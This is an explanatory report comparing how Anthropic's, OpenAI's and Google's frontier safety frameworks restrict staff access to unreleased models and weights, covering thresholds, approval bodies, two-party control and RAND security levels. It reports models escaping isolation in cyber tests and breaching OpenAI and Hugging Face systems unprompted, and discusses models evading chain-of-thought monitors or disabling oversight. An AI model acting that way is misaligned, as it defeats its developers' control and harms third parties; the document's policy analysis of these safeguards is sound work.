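# How frontier AI companies' safety frameworks limit staff access to unreleased models

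## What an internal access provision is and where to find one

The companies that train the most capable AI models publish documents called frontier safety frameworks, which state how each company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or the loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since done the same. Most of the text in these documents concerns release to the public, but a smaller part concerns the company's own staff while nobody outside the company can use a model, which may already be doing work inside it.

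Using an unreleased model inside the company that developed it is internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines the term as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes this from development, when the tool is not yet operational. An internal access provision is a passage in a safety framework that limits which staff may access or use an unreleased model, or sets conditions on their access or use. These provisions are easy to miss because they seldom have their own heading. They may be in the security section, in an appendix of example safeguards, or in one cell of a long table.

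### Why a company limits its own staff

The most familiar reason to limit staff access is the risk that someone will steal the model weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Customers never get the weights; they send text to the company's servers and get text back, and the company can filter the exchange, log it and close the account. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without these controls. Any employee who can read the weights could steal them, and so could an outsider who steals that employee's credentials.

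In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security standard at the time had to stop. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main scenario for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats the safeguards, was more likely to cause that than a theft, and the few employees capable of stealing weights hardly changed the risk. This argument is reasonable for that scenario but much weaker for one in which a single well-funded buyer of stolen weights could cause the harm.

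An employee can also do harm without stealing anything. Companies keep helpful-only models, versions that comply with requests without the usual refusals, and Kwon and Casper report that staff often use them for research. Companies can't simply delete these models, because they need them for testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing for dangerous abilities on a version that almost never refuses, to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Someone has to run that version, so an insider, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, alone or for someone else, may already have access to what an outsider would need a jailbreak to reach. Kwon and Casper add that staff with the right permissions can rewrite a system's standing instructions, and could make it harmful out of malice or just by writing them badly.

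The model itself also gets access. Inside the company, it may have permissions similar to an engineer's, such as reading private code, writing to experimental code and launching training runs, which customers' versions never get. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had instructed them to target. A model with an engineer's permissions starts with much more access than those isolated models had.

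Limiting how many staff have access helps least with this last problem, because a model can misbehave even if only fifty careful people can run it. Kwon and Casper argue that once one AI system can invoke others and change the code they depend on, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. A company worried about its models' behavior has to restrict what the models may access as well as who may run them.

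Restricting access has drawbacks too. Kwon and Casper think companies face very strong commercial pressure to use their best models internally, especially for AI research, and researchers without access have to use weaker ones. Tight limits also leave fewer staff able to notice when something goes wrong.

### The weights and the use of the model

An internal access provision can restrict access to a model's weights or interface access, which means using the model through company software without being able to copy its weights. An employee can have either kind of access without the other. Mistakes with weights are harder to undo, because a company can log, slow down and withdraw interface access but can't recover a copy of the weights that has left the company.

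OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separates access to model weights from access through an interface. Its security table has one row for unreleased weights, another for interface access and a third for insider threats. Anthropic's policy changelog (2026) still includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to give researchers good tools that involve no direct access to weights. The distinction matters because, of the concerns above, controls on weights mainly address theft. They do nothing to stop an employee from misusing a helpful-only model through an approved interface, and little to stop a model from misbehaving while doing approved work.

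Two ideas from ordinary computer security recur in these passages. Least privilege is the rule that each person gets only the access their job requires. Under role-based access control, the company attaches permissions to job roles, and each person gets the permissions of the roles they hold.

| Role (invented example) | Weights | Helpful-only version | Ordinary internal version |
|---|---|---|---|
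| Training engineer | Yes, for one training run, until it ends | No | Yes |
| Safety tester | No | Yes, through a logged interface | Yes |
| Sales manager | No | No | Only once launch preparations begin |

Under role-based access control, someone who moves from safety testing to sales loses access to the helpful-only version on the day of the move, without anyone having to remember to revoke a personal exception. The contents of the cells reflect least privilege, because the tester can question the model without a copy of the weights and the engineer can train it without a version stripped of refusals. A company can have role-based access control without least privilege. If it attaches every permission to a single "researcher" role and gives that role to three thousand people, it restricts almost nothing.

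### The documents and their dates

The comparison relies mainly on four documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the companies' own accounts of how they handle the most serious risks. OpenAI (2026) also published a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices align with new laws in California and the European Union. The fourth is Google's Frontier Safety Framework (2026), which its AI laboratory Google DeepMind maintains. Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others also have frameworks, but these usually contain less about staff.

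| Document | Publisher | Version and date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | No later version apparent |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Rewrite announced August 2026; no successor apparent |
| Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | 28 May 2026 | No later version apparent |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | No later version apparent |

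Only the Preparedness Framework is visibly being replaced. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, says the company will "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was already in progress. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the rewrite to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyber capability. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical, and the other companies use different names.

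On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI was still measuring against the existing framework, though it had written in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

In late September, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported on a higher security level and new "tracked" tiers below Google's main thresholds. The article most likely describes version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April, rather than a newer version. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April text already had both features. Google DeepMind listed 3.1 as the latest version in July, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still uses the tracked tiers that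 3.1 introduced.

Anthropic revises its policy more often than the other companies do. The policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between late February and early July 2026, so quotations from it need a version number.

### Four strengths of statement

Some sentences in these documents bind the company more strongly than others, and readers can easily miss the difference when a summary calls them all "safety commitments".

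A commitment is a statement that the company will do something, and the company breaks its word if it doesn't. Anthropic makes several commitments about its Risk Reports, which are periodic public assessments of the risks of its models and the safeguards in place. One is that at least 200 employees will receive the final, unredacted text.

A public goal is weaker. The company states what it aims to achieve and agrees to report on the result. Anthropic collects such goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and in the policy it calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals". In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they discover. It said it had "moderate confidence" of meeting that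 date. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. If it had missed the date, it would only have had to explain this publicly in its next Risk Report.

A recommendation to the industry states what every developer ought to do. The company that writes it does not promise to do it alone.

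The remaining kind is a description of present practice. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as a record of its "current technical and organizational processes", and the security table is written in the present tense. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is another description, arranged by stage from research through internal deployment to release. A description can become false after publication without the company breaking a promise, unless the company has also agreed to keep it current. OpenAI has a procedure for this, with yearly assessments and a published log of material changes. Anthropic has promised to keep its practices in line with what its Risk Reports describe, or to track and report noteworthy departures. Where a law requires the description, a false one may also have legal consequences.

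Some passages could be read as either commitments or examples. The security controls in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, including the least-privilege clause, begin with "We will require", which is the language of commitment. But they appear in an appendix whose title describes its contents as illustrative, and OpenAI warns at the start of that appendix that the safeguards should not be taken as a definitive list.

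### Anthropic's three columns

Anthropic's policy is the best place to compare provisions of different strengths, because since version 3.0 it has listed them in separate columns. The table has a row for each of four capability thresholds: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The left column describes the threshold, the middle column gives the plan Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and the right column gives its recommendations for the whole industry. Under most of these recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that some catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. A structured argument of this sort, with evidence that a given use of a model is acceptably safe, is called a safety case.

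Anthropic says the split addresses a collective action problem. It argues that if it alone stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. Earlier versions of its policy read like a pledge to pause in that situation. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. A footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors fell short, so the earlier promises were also conditional, though less openly. They still wanted more unconditional promises, and they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

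The table's columns separate Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry, and that distinction matters for staff access. In the row on automated research, the right-hand column recommends that safeguards should hold even against a company's most privileged employees, including its chief executive. Anthropic's own plan for that row is to log and analyse critical AI-development activity, partly to catch insiders. An appendix goes further if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past that row's threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument along the lines of the industry recommendation.

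The middle column also needs some caution. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the column only summarises commitments from elsewhere, and some of its entries are Roadmap goals. The bug-bounty goal, for example, appears there under the words "We will", so a reader who stopped at the column would take it for a commitment and miss that Anthropic rated its confidence as moderate.

### A yardstick for access provisions

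Any access provision can be judged on whether it is specific, checkable and enforced. It is specific if two people who knew all the facts would agree on whether the company had kept it, checkable if someone outside the company could find out whether it had, and enforced if a breach has a definite consequence. The three clauses below are invented examples for calibrating these judgments.

| Invented clause | Specific | Checkable | Enforced |
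|---|---|---|---|
| "Access is restricted." | No | No | No |
| "Access is limited to authorised staff and reviewed regularly." | Partly | No | No |
| "No more than 50 people may have access to the weights of an unreleased model. The security team reviews the list every 30 days. An outside auditor checks both rules each year and publishes the result." | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Any company that uses passwords can truthfully state that "access is restricted." The clause about authorised staff is more informative because it shows that a list exists and that somebody reviews it. But the company decides whom to authorise and what counts as regular, so it could authorise every employee and review the list once every four years without breaking its promise, and an outsider would have no way to find out.

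Everyone would agree on what breaches the clause with the numbers, such as giving access to fifty-one people or holding a review on day 31. The public doesn't see the list, but it does see the auditor's verdict, whose reliability depends on the auditor's independence and access to the logs. The clause gets only "partly" on enforcement because the only consequence of a breach is embarrassment. To earn a full "yes", it would need to specify a further consequence, such as the company suspending internal use of the model until it has fixed the list, or a regulator being able to impose a fine.

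The yardstick measures how specific a promise is, not how much it improves safety. A cap of 5,000 people is as specific as a cap of 50. There are also reasonable objections to specificity. Anthropic gave up fixed lists of required controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid", and in 2024 it kept its description of planned security measures general to avoid helping attackers. Those objections are strongest against publishing the details of a defence. It is harder to see what an attacker would gain from learning that a company reviews its access list every 30 days.

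How firmly a company commits itself has to be judged separately from the three tests. A sentence in Anthropic's right-hand column could name a number, an interval and an auditor, and pass all three, even though Anthropic has not promised to follow it.

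## When the rules begin and who must approve internal use

Most of the limits in these documents take effect only when something triggers them, usually a model reaching a capability threshold. Even a low threshold may not limit staff access to an unreleased model, because a company can exempt its own staff from the required safeguards until release or test the model too late. If researchers work with a model for four months before anyone measures its capabilities, the threshold has no effect during those months.

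### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Before a deployment that falls under the framework, staff run automated tests and compare the scores with warning levels that OpenAI chose in advance. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The scores inform the group's judgement but don't determine it. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a slower study, such as a laboratory trial or an outside evaluation.

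Use inside the company can count as a deployment. OpenAI's list of covered deployments includes agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, even if only staff will ever use them. The agent must be "significant" and represent a substantial increase in what AI can do, so a modest update to an existing internal tool would normally not be covered. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

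A model at OpenAI's High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its general rule is that a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. In the table that applies this rule to each category, OpenAI requires much less for internal deployment.

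| Category | What High means | Security controls | Safeguards before external release | Safeguards for internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Yes | Yes, against misuse | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes, against misuse | Against misalignment, if the deployment is "large-scale" |
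| AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Yes | None listed | None listed |

Surprisingly, self-improvement triggers only security controls, even though a company would mostly use that ability on its own work. Cybersecurity is the only category in which High triggers safeguards for internal use. OpenAI reasons that a model able to get past sandboxing (running software in a sealed-off environment) or monitoring could damage the company's ability to track every other risk. This is a good reason, but it applies equally to a research agent with permission to edit the monitoring code.

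OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale". It could refer to the number of staff, the number of copies running, the computing power or the breadth of the model's permissions, and a deployment could be large by one of these measures and small by another. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as a probable consequence of High cyber ability.

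If the requirement does apply, OpenAI has to show that it has closed every plausible known route by which a misaligned model, one acting against its developers' intentions, could cause severe harm. It can use one or more of five arguments: the model cannot act on its own at the level needed to cause the harm, it reliably holds to human values, it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm, human and AI overseers would catch harmful actions in time, or the system denies the model the tools and permissions it would need. All five concern the model's behaviour or reach rather than how many employees may use it, so OpenAI could meet this requirement and still give every employee access.

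The framework also has a second tier of abilities that OpenAI is still studying. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long and harmful sequence of actions without human direction. To address this, OpenAI suggests requiring a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High in any tracked category, whatever the scale of use. Taken literally, this would extend the internal rules to biology and self-improvement. But the suggestion appears under the heading "Potential response", which makes it weaker than the main table.

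At the Critical level, the rule for internal use is much clearer. Critical means a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. A forecast that a model will reach this level is enough to trigger the requirement. In all three categories, the table requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified any, which weakens the rule. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its Astra model, it paused the internal activities that fell short of new controls, a narrower step than halting development.

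### "In some cases" and the newer stage rule

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It counts a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But it covers internal use more narrowly. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessment and mitigation processes to models that people outside the company can use. It applies them to internal use only "in some cases", and only for risks that come from getting around oversight.

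That wording covers only some internal deployments, which OpenAI doesn't identify there, and only one kind of risk. It would cover a model that disabled its own monitor, but not an employee who used the same model to plan a cyberattack. The security measures for unreleased weights are in a separate part of the document.

The tiers for loss of control are the best clue to which cases OpenAI has in mind. A model reaches Tier 2 when it works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. At Tier 3 it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading control. It would make sense for the framework to cover internal use as a model approaches these tiers, but this is an inference, and OpenAI calls the tiers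 exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for further development and internal use. It then records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail.

OpenAI's November 2026 document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, has a different trigger. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI reviews a model's safety before the model moves from one stage to the next. Before staff can use a model outside the research sandbox, OpenAI tests how well aligned it is and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security limits. Others replay records of work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave.

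The review takes place when a model moves out of the sandbox because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Since the move triggers the review, nobody has to decide first whether the model is High or the deployment large-scale. This fills much of the gap in the 2025 table. However, it is still a description of practice, and researchers who use a model inside the sandbox fall under a different regime that relies on containment and monitoring.

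OpenAI has been moving some triggers earlier still. It reported that by August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High for cyber ability. Comparing a new model with a known one is cruder than using a threshold but easier to apply quickly. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

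### Google's review of "high-risk" internal use

Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google checks for them with early warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold below each level, meant to flag a model before it could reach the level unnoticed between assessments. A full assessment is due before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Google also assesses models during development "as appropriate", but it sets no comparable deadline for a model that stays inside the company.

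Whether the rules cover internal use depends on the type of risk. For misuse, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, Google requires deployment safeguards only before external deployment and explicitly exempts internal deployment and further development. It currently judges that ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, adequately address the risk of insiders misusing such a model. That might be true if only a few dozen vetted engineers have access, but it is harder to accept for a cyber model available to many thousands of staff. Google doesn't give evidence for this judgment.

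The rule for AI research ability is different because the main danger is the company's own use of the model. Google defines two levels. A model reaches the first, acceleration, when Google has used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the second, automation, when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

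Once a model is at either level, Google staff choose safeguards, such as monitoring or limits on what the model can touch. They test whether the model or an attacker could get around these safeguards, and write an assessment of the remaining risk with a safety case. A "high-risk" internal deployment can go ahead only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Of the four main documents, Google's has the clearest rule that approval must come before internal use.

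It is hard to tell when the rule applies. Google uses "high-risk" where OpenAI and Anthropic use "large-scale", and the sections that impose the review don't define the term. "High-risk" is arguably the better test, because a few engineers with an agent that can rewrite training code may be more dangerous than thousands of employees with a chat window. But it leaves more to Google's judgement than a head count would.

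The acceleration level also has a timing problem. A model meets the level only after Google has used the model and progress has sped up, so Google may first learn that a review was necessary from the very use that needed it. An alert threshold set well below the level would help, and Google may act on an alert before a model reaches the level. Further development remains exempt from the deployment safeguards in any case.

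In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant harm that falls short of severe. The level relevant to internal use concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically, taking high-risk internal deployments into account, and adds safeguards if the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. Some duties therefore now begin before a model can speed up or automate research, but they are lighter. Google doesn't require a safety case at this level, and it can accept a model without new safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. The other tracked level, for weapons, changes nothing for staff because it follows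 the misuse rule.

When Google assesses misuse, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. That factor doesn't appear in the corresponding list for research ability and misalignment, which Google uses in its internal review. The omission is sensible, since a competitor's weaker safeguards don't make an agent inside Google safer.

### Anthropic's duty to report

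Anthropic's policy also has thresholds, but for internal use their main effect is to require a published report. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly deployed model. The report also covers any internally deployed model that could pose risks from automated research or from high-stakes misalignment (a model with wide access sabotaging important work), if those risks significantly exceed the risks of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", a phrase the policy also doesn't quantify.

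If Anthropic finds such a model between reports, and the model's risks also significantly exceed those the company has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes the finding, and staff may have been using the model for some time by then. The policy sets no deadline for making the finding. If staff get a new model on 1 March and the company concludes on 20 April that the model's risks are significantly greater, it could publish the analysis as late as 20 May, eighty days after first use, and still comply with the policy.

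This rule requires Anthropic to report, but doesn't require it to withhold the model from anyone while it writes the report. If Anthropic decides to deploy such a model internally between Risk Reports, the next one has to explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. Managers may decide more carefully if they know they will have to defend the decision in writing.

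For internal models, the rule covers only misalignment and automated research, while the equivalent duty for public releases also covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate row for cyber ability, which therefore matters only as part of another risk, for example if it would help a misaligned model break into the systems that train its successor. Anthropic notes that the policy isn't comprehensive and that the company meets legal requirements through separate documents.

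### Three definitions of automated research

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have a threshold for AI that does AI research, but they define it differently enough that a model could cross one company's threshold without crossing another's.

| Threshold | Definition | Effect on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
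| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Safety case and approval before high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost | Same as acceleration |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Can replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | None by itself; Anthropic promises delay in some situations that depend on competitors |

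In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a combined gain of nine times. Progress at double the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. This is a demanding test, and Anthropic clarified it in July 2026 in a way that makes it harder to meet. A model does not cross the threshold if AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, whereas steady progress may simply continue. AI could therefore be doing most of the company's research without crossing the threshold, though the reporting duty could already apply.

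### The 14-day wait

The rule that most directly delays internal use at Anthropic is a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. The rule isn't in Anthropic's policy. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced it as an experiment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026.

Anthropic's two-week wait is more specific than any passage about internal use in the policy itself. It also applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone has found that it crosses a threshold. The wait could give testers time to notice a problem before researchers use the model to help develop its successor. But it limits only that use, not the number of users, and outsiders can't see when Anthropic's researchers first use a model.

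Where the promise appears also affects how easily Anthropic can end it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, must propose any change to the policy. The board must approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, and Anthropic must publish it by the day it takes effect. These requirements don't apply to an experiment announced in an essay.

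### Who gives approval

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and leadership decides. After reviewing the safeguards for a deployment, the group can recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. Leadership can accept or reject this advice, or decide without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Only the board is above leadership in this process. It can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports. According to 日本時事新聞, under the November 2026 description the group "may" review decisions at each stage, so its involvement is optional.

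Google's rule requires approval from the "appropriate governance function." Google describes its governance as legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but the description includes no committee or job title, so outsiders can't tell who must give the approval.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, and with it any deployment or development plans that follow from it. The officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, which could cover internal use, though Anthropic doesn't list which decisions are relevant. The board and the Trust normally receive the report after it is approved, but they must approve it themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its own models add little danger because competitors' models already pose the same danger.

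OpenAI can make a similar argument under different conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Neither company requires consent from anyone outside its own governance.

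The chief executive has the final say on internal use at OpenAI and shares it at Anthropic, but is also responsible for beating competitors to the next model. One argument for this arrangement is that staff start using new internal versions often, and a board that had to approve each one would either delay the work or sign off without reading. A rule that sent only the most dangerous internal deployments to the board would avoid both problems, but none of these companies has adopted one as a general requirement.

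### Fifty researchers and a model that can hack

Suppose a company has finished training a model that can break into reasonably well-defended networks without help. Its cyber ability would be High but not Critical under OpenAI's framework, and it falls below every company's research-automation threshold. It has no release date. Fifty researchers start using it through the company's coding tool, outside the research sandbox, to improve the next model. Below is how each company's documents would apply to this model on the first day of use.

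| Document | What it requires on day one | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Security controls; review by the Safety Advisory Group if the model is a significant agent that advances the frontier | Fifty users counting as "large-scale", which would add misalignment safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No clear requirement to assess the risk of this internal use; the security measures for unreleased weights apply | A risk that the model will get around oversight, "in some cases" |
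| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Baseline controls on staff, and adequate security for the weights if the model has reached the cyber level | Reaching the stealth level, which would require a risk assessment, and approval if the use is high-risk |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No report on this model, and no limit on the fifty | A finding of significantly greater misalignment risk, which would start the 30-day clock |

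OpenAI's framework requires the most here because it is the only one with a cyber threshold that affects internal use. But its safeguards for the model itself apply only if access for fifty people counts as a large-scale deployment, and OpenAI could reasonably say it doesn't. The company's more recent practice applies more clearly because these researchers are working outside the sandbox, so the alignment and monitoring tests described in November would have to come before Monday.

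Google's framework would require less for internal use than its cyber threshold might suggest. A model that reaches the cyber level needs deployment safeguards only when outsiders get access, and the full assessment that would establish its level may not have happened yet. The stealth level is the most likely reason stricter requirements would apply. A model that can break into networks may also be good at avoiding basic oversight, though having the first ability doesn't prove it has the second.

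Anthropic's policy would allow all fifty to start at once, but the 14-day wait would delay them because improving the next model is capabilities research. The wait as announced would not delay them if they were testing the company's own defences instead.

Now suppose each researcher runs 200 copies of the model as agents that do the research unsupervised. There are still fifty people, but they are running 10,000 agents, as many as OpenAI used on a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI would find it much harder to deny that this is large-scale. Anthropic would probably have to cover the model in its next Risk Report, and to publish an analysis within 30 days if it found the risks significantly greater than any it had already analysed publicly. Google's answer would still depend on whether the model had reached the stealth level, because its research thresholds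 concern what the model can do or has already sped up, and adding agents doesn't by itself meet either threshold.

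## Limits on who can reach the model weights

Staff can use a model through an interface, so a company can give far fewer people access to the weights than to the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that most uses of the weights don't require the freedom to read or copy them.

### How a request for access works

In May 2025, Anthropic described a system it calls two-party control, which limits access to model weights. For example, an engineer who needs to repair a damaged checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, must prove her identity with a physical security key and write down why she needs access. A second person must approve the request when she makes it. Her permission expires automatically after a limited period, and the company monitors and logs access to the weights.

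A stolen password is useless without the key. The approver can judge the written reason, and investigators can compare it with what the employee actually did. Because a second person must agree, an attacker who takes over one account is less likely to get the weights.

Permissions that expire reduce the number of accounts an attacker could use at any given time. Suppose 200 engineers each need the weights for four hours a month. If all of them have permanent access, an attacker can use any of the 200 accounts at any hour. With four-hour permissions, the engineers have a total of 800 hours of access in a 720-hour month, so on average about one account is open at a time. Even if everyone requests access during the same 160 working hours, the average is five accounts. The security team also has far fewer sessions to watch.

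The approval system can fail if a busy colleague approves requests without reading them or if two employees collude. An engineer with a legitimate reason and a valid approval could also copy the weights while her permission lasts. Anthropic's main defense against copying is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a thief needs all of them. At a gigabyte per second, copying two terabytes takes about 33 minutes, but at a megabyte per second it takes 23 days, which gives the company time to notice.

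Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and didn't publish a rate. Its next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some evidently existed. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this kind of limit. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

### RAND's five security levels

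The terms "SL3" and "RAND SL4" in safety frameworks refer to a scale from the same RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. It then listed 38 ways to steal weights, and the experts estimated how feasible each would be for each group. Each security level is the protection a company needs to stop the corresponding group, and it includes the measures of the levels below it.

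| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures that affect staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Least privilege; a log of access |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Hardware security keys; logs of all sensitive actions |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Software that makes copying hard; approval by several people; an insider threat programme |
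| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data; occasional integrity tests of employees |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervised access for everyone, on a completely isolated network |

Level 3 is the first to cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2. RAND groups insiders with criminal hackers because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. One of its main recommendations at level 3 is to reduce the number of people authorised to reach the weights.

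The experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some said that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts it aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND thinks better software can ease the trade-off between security and research, because researchers who can do their work through a restricted interface don't need the weight files.

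RAND explicitly says its lists of measures are information for security teams, not a compliance regime. A company that cites level 3 may therefore mean that it aims to stop level 3 attackers, without promising every measure on the list. RAND considered level 5 out of reach in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn level 5 into a standard for AI data centres.

Companies don't usually publish the level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk about data centres and model weights on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. The speaker called this only an informed guess, since nobody states it publicly.

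### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

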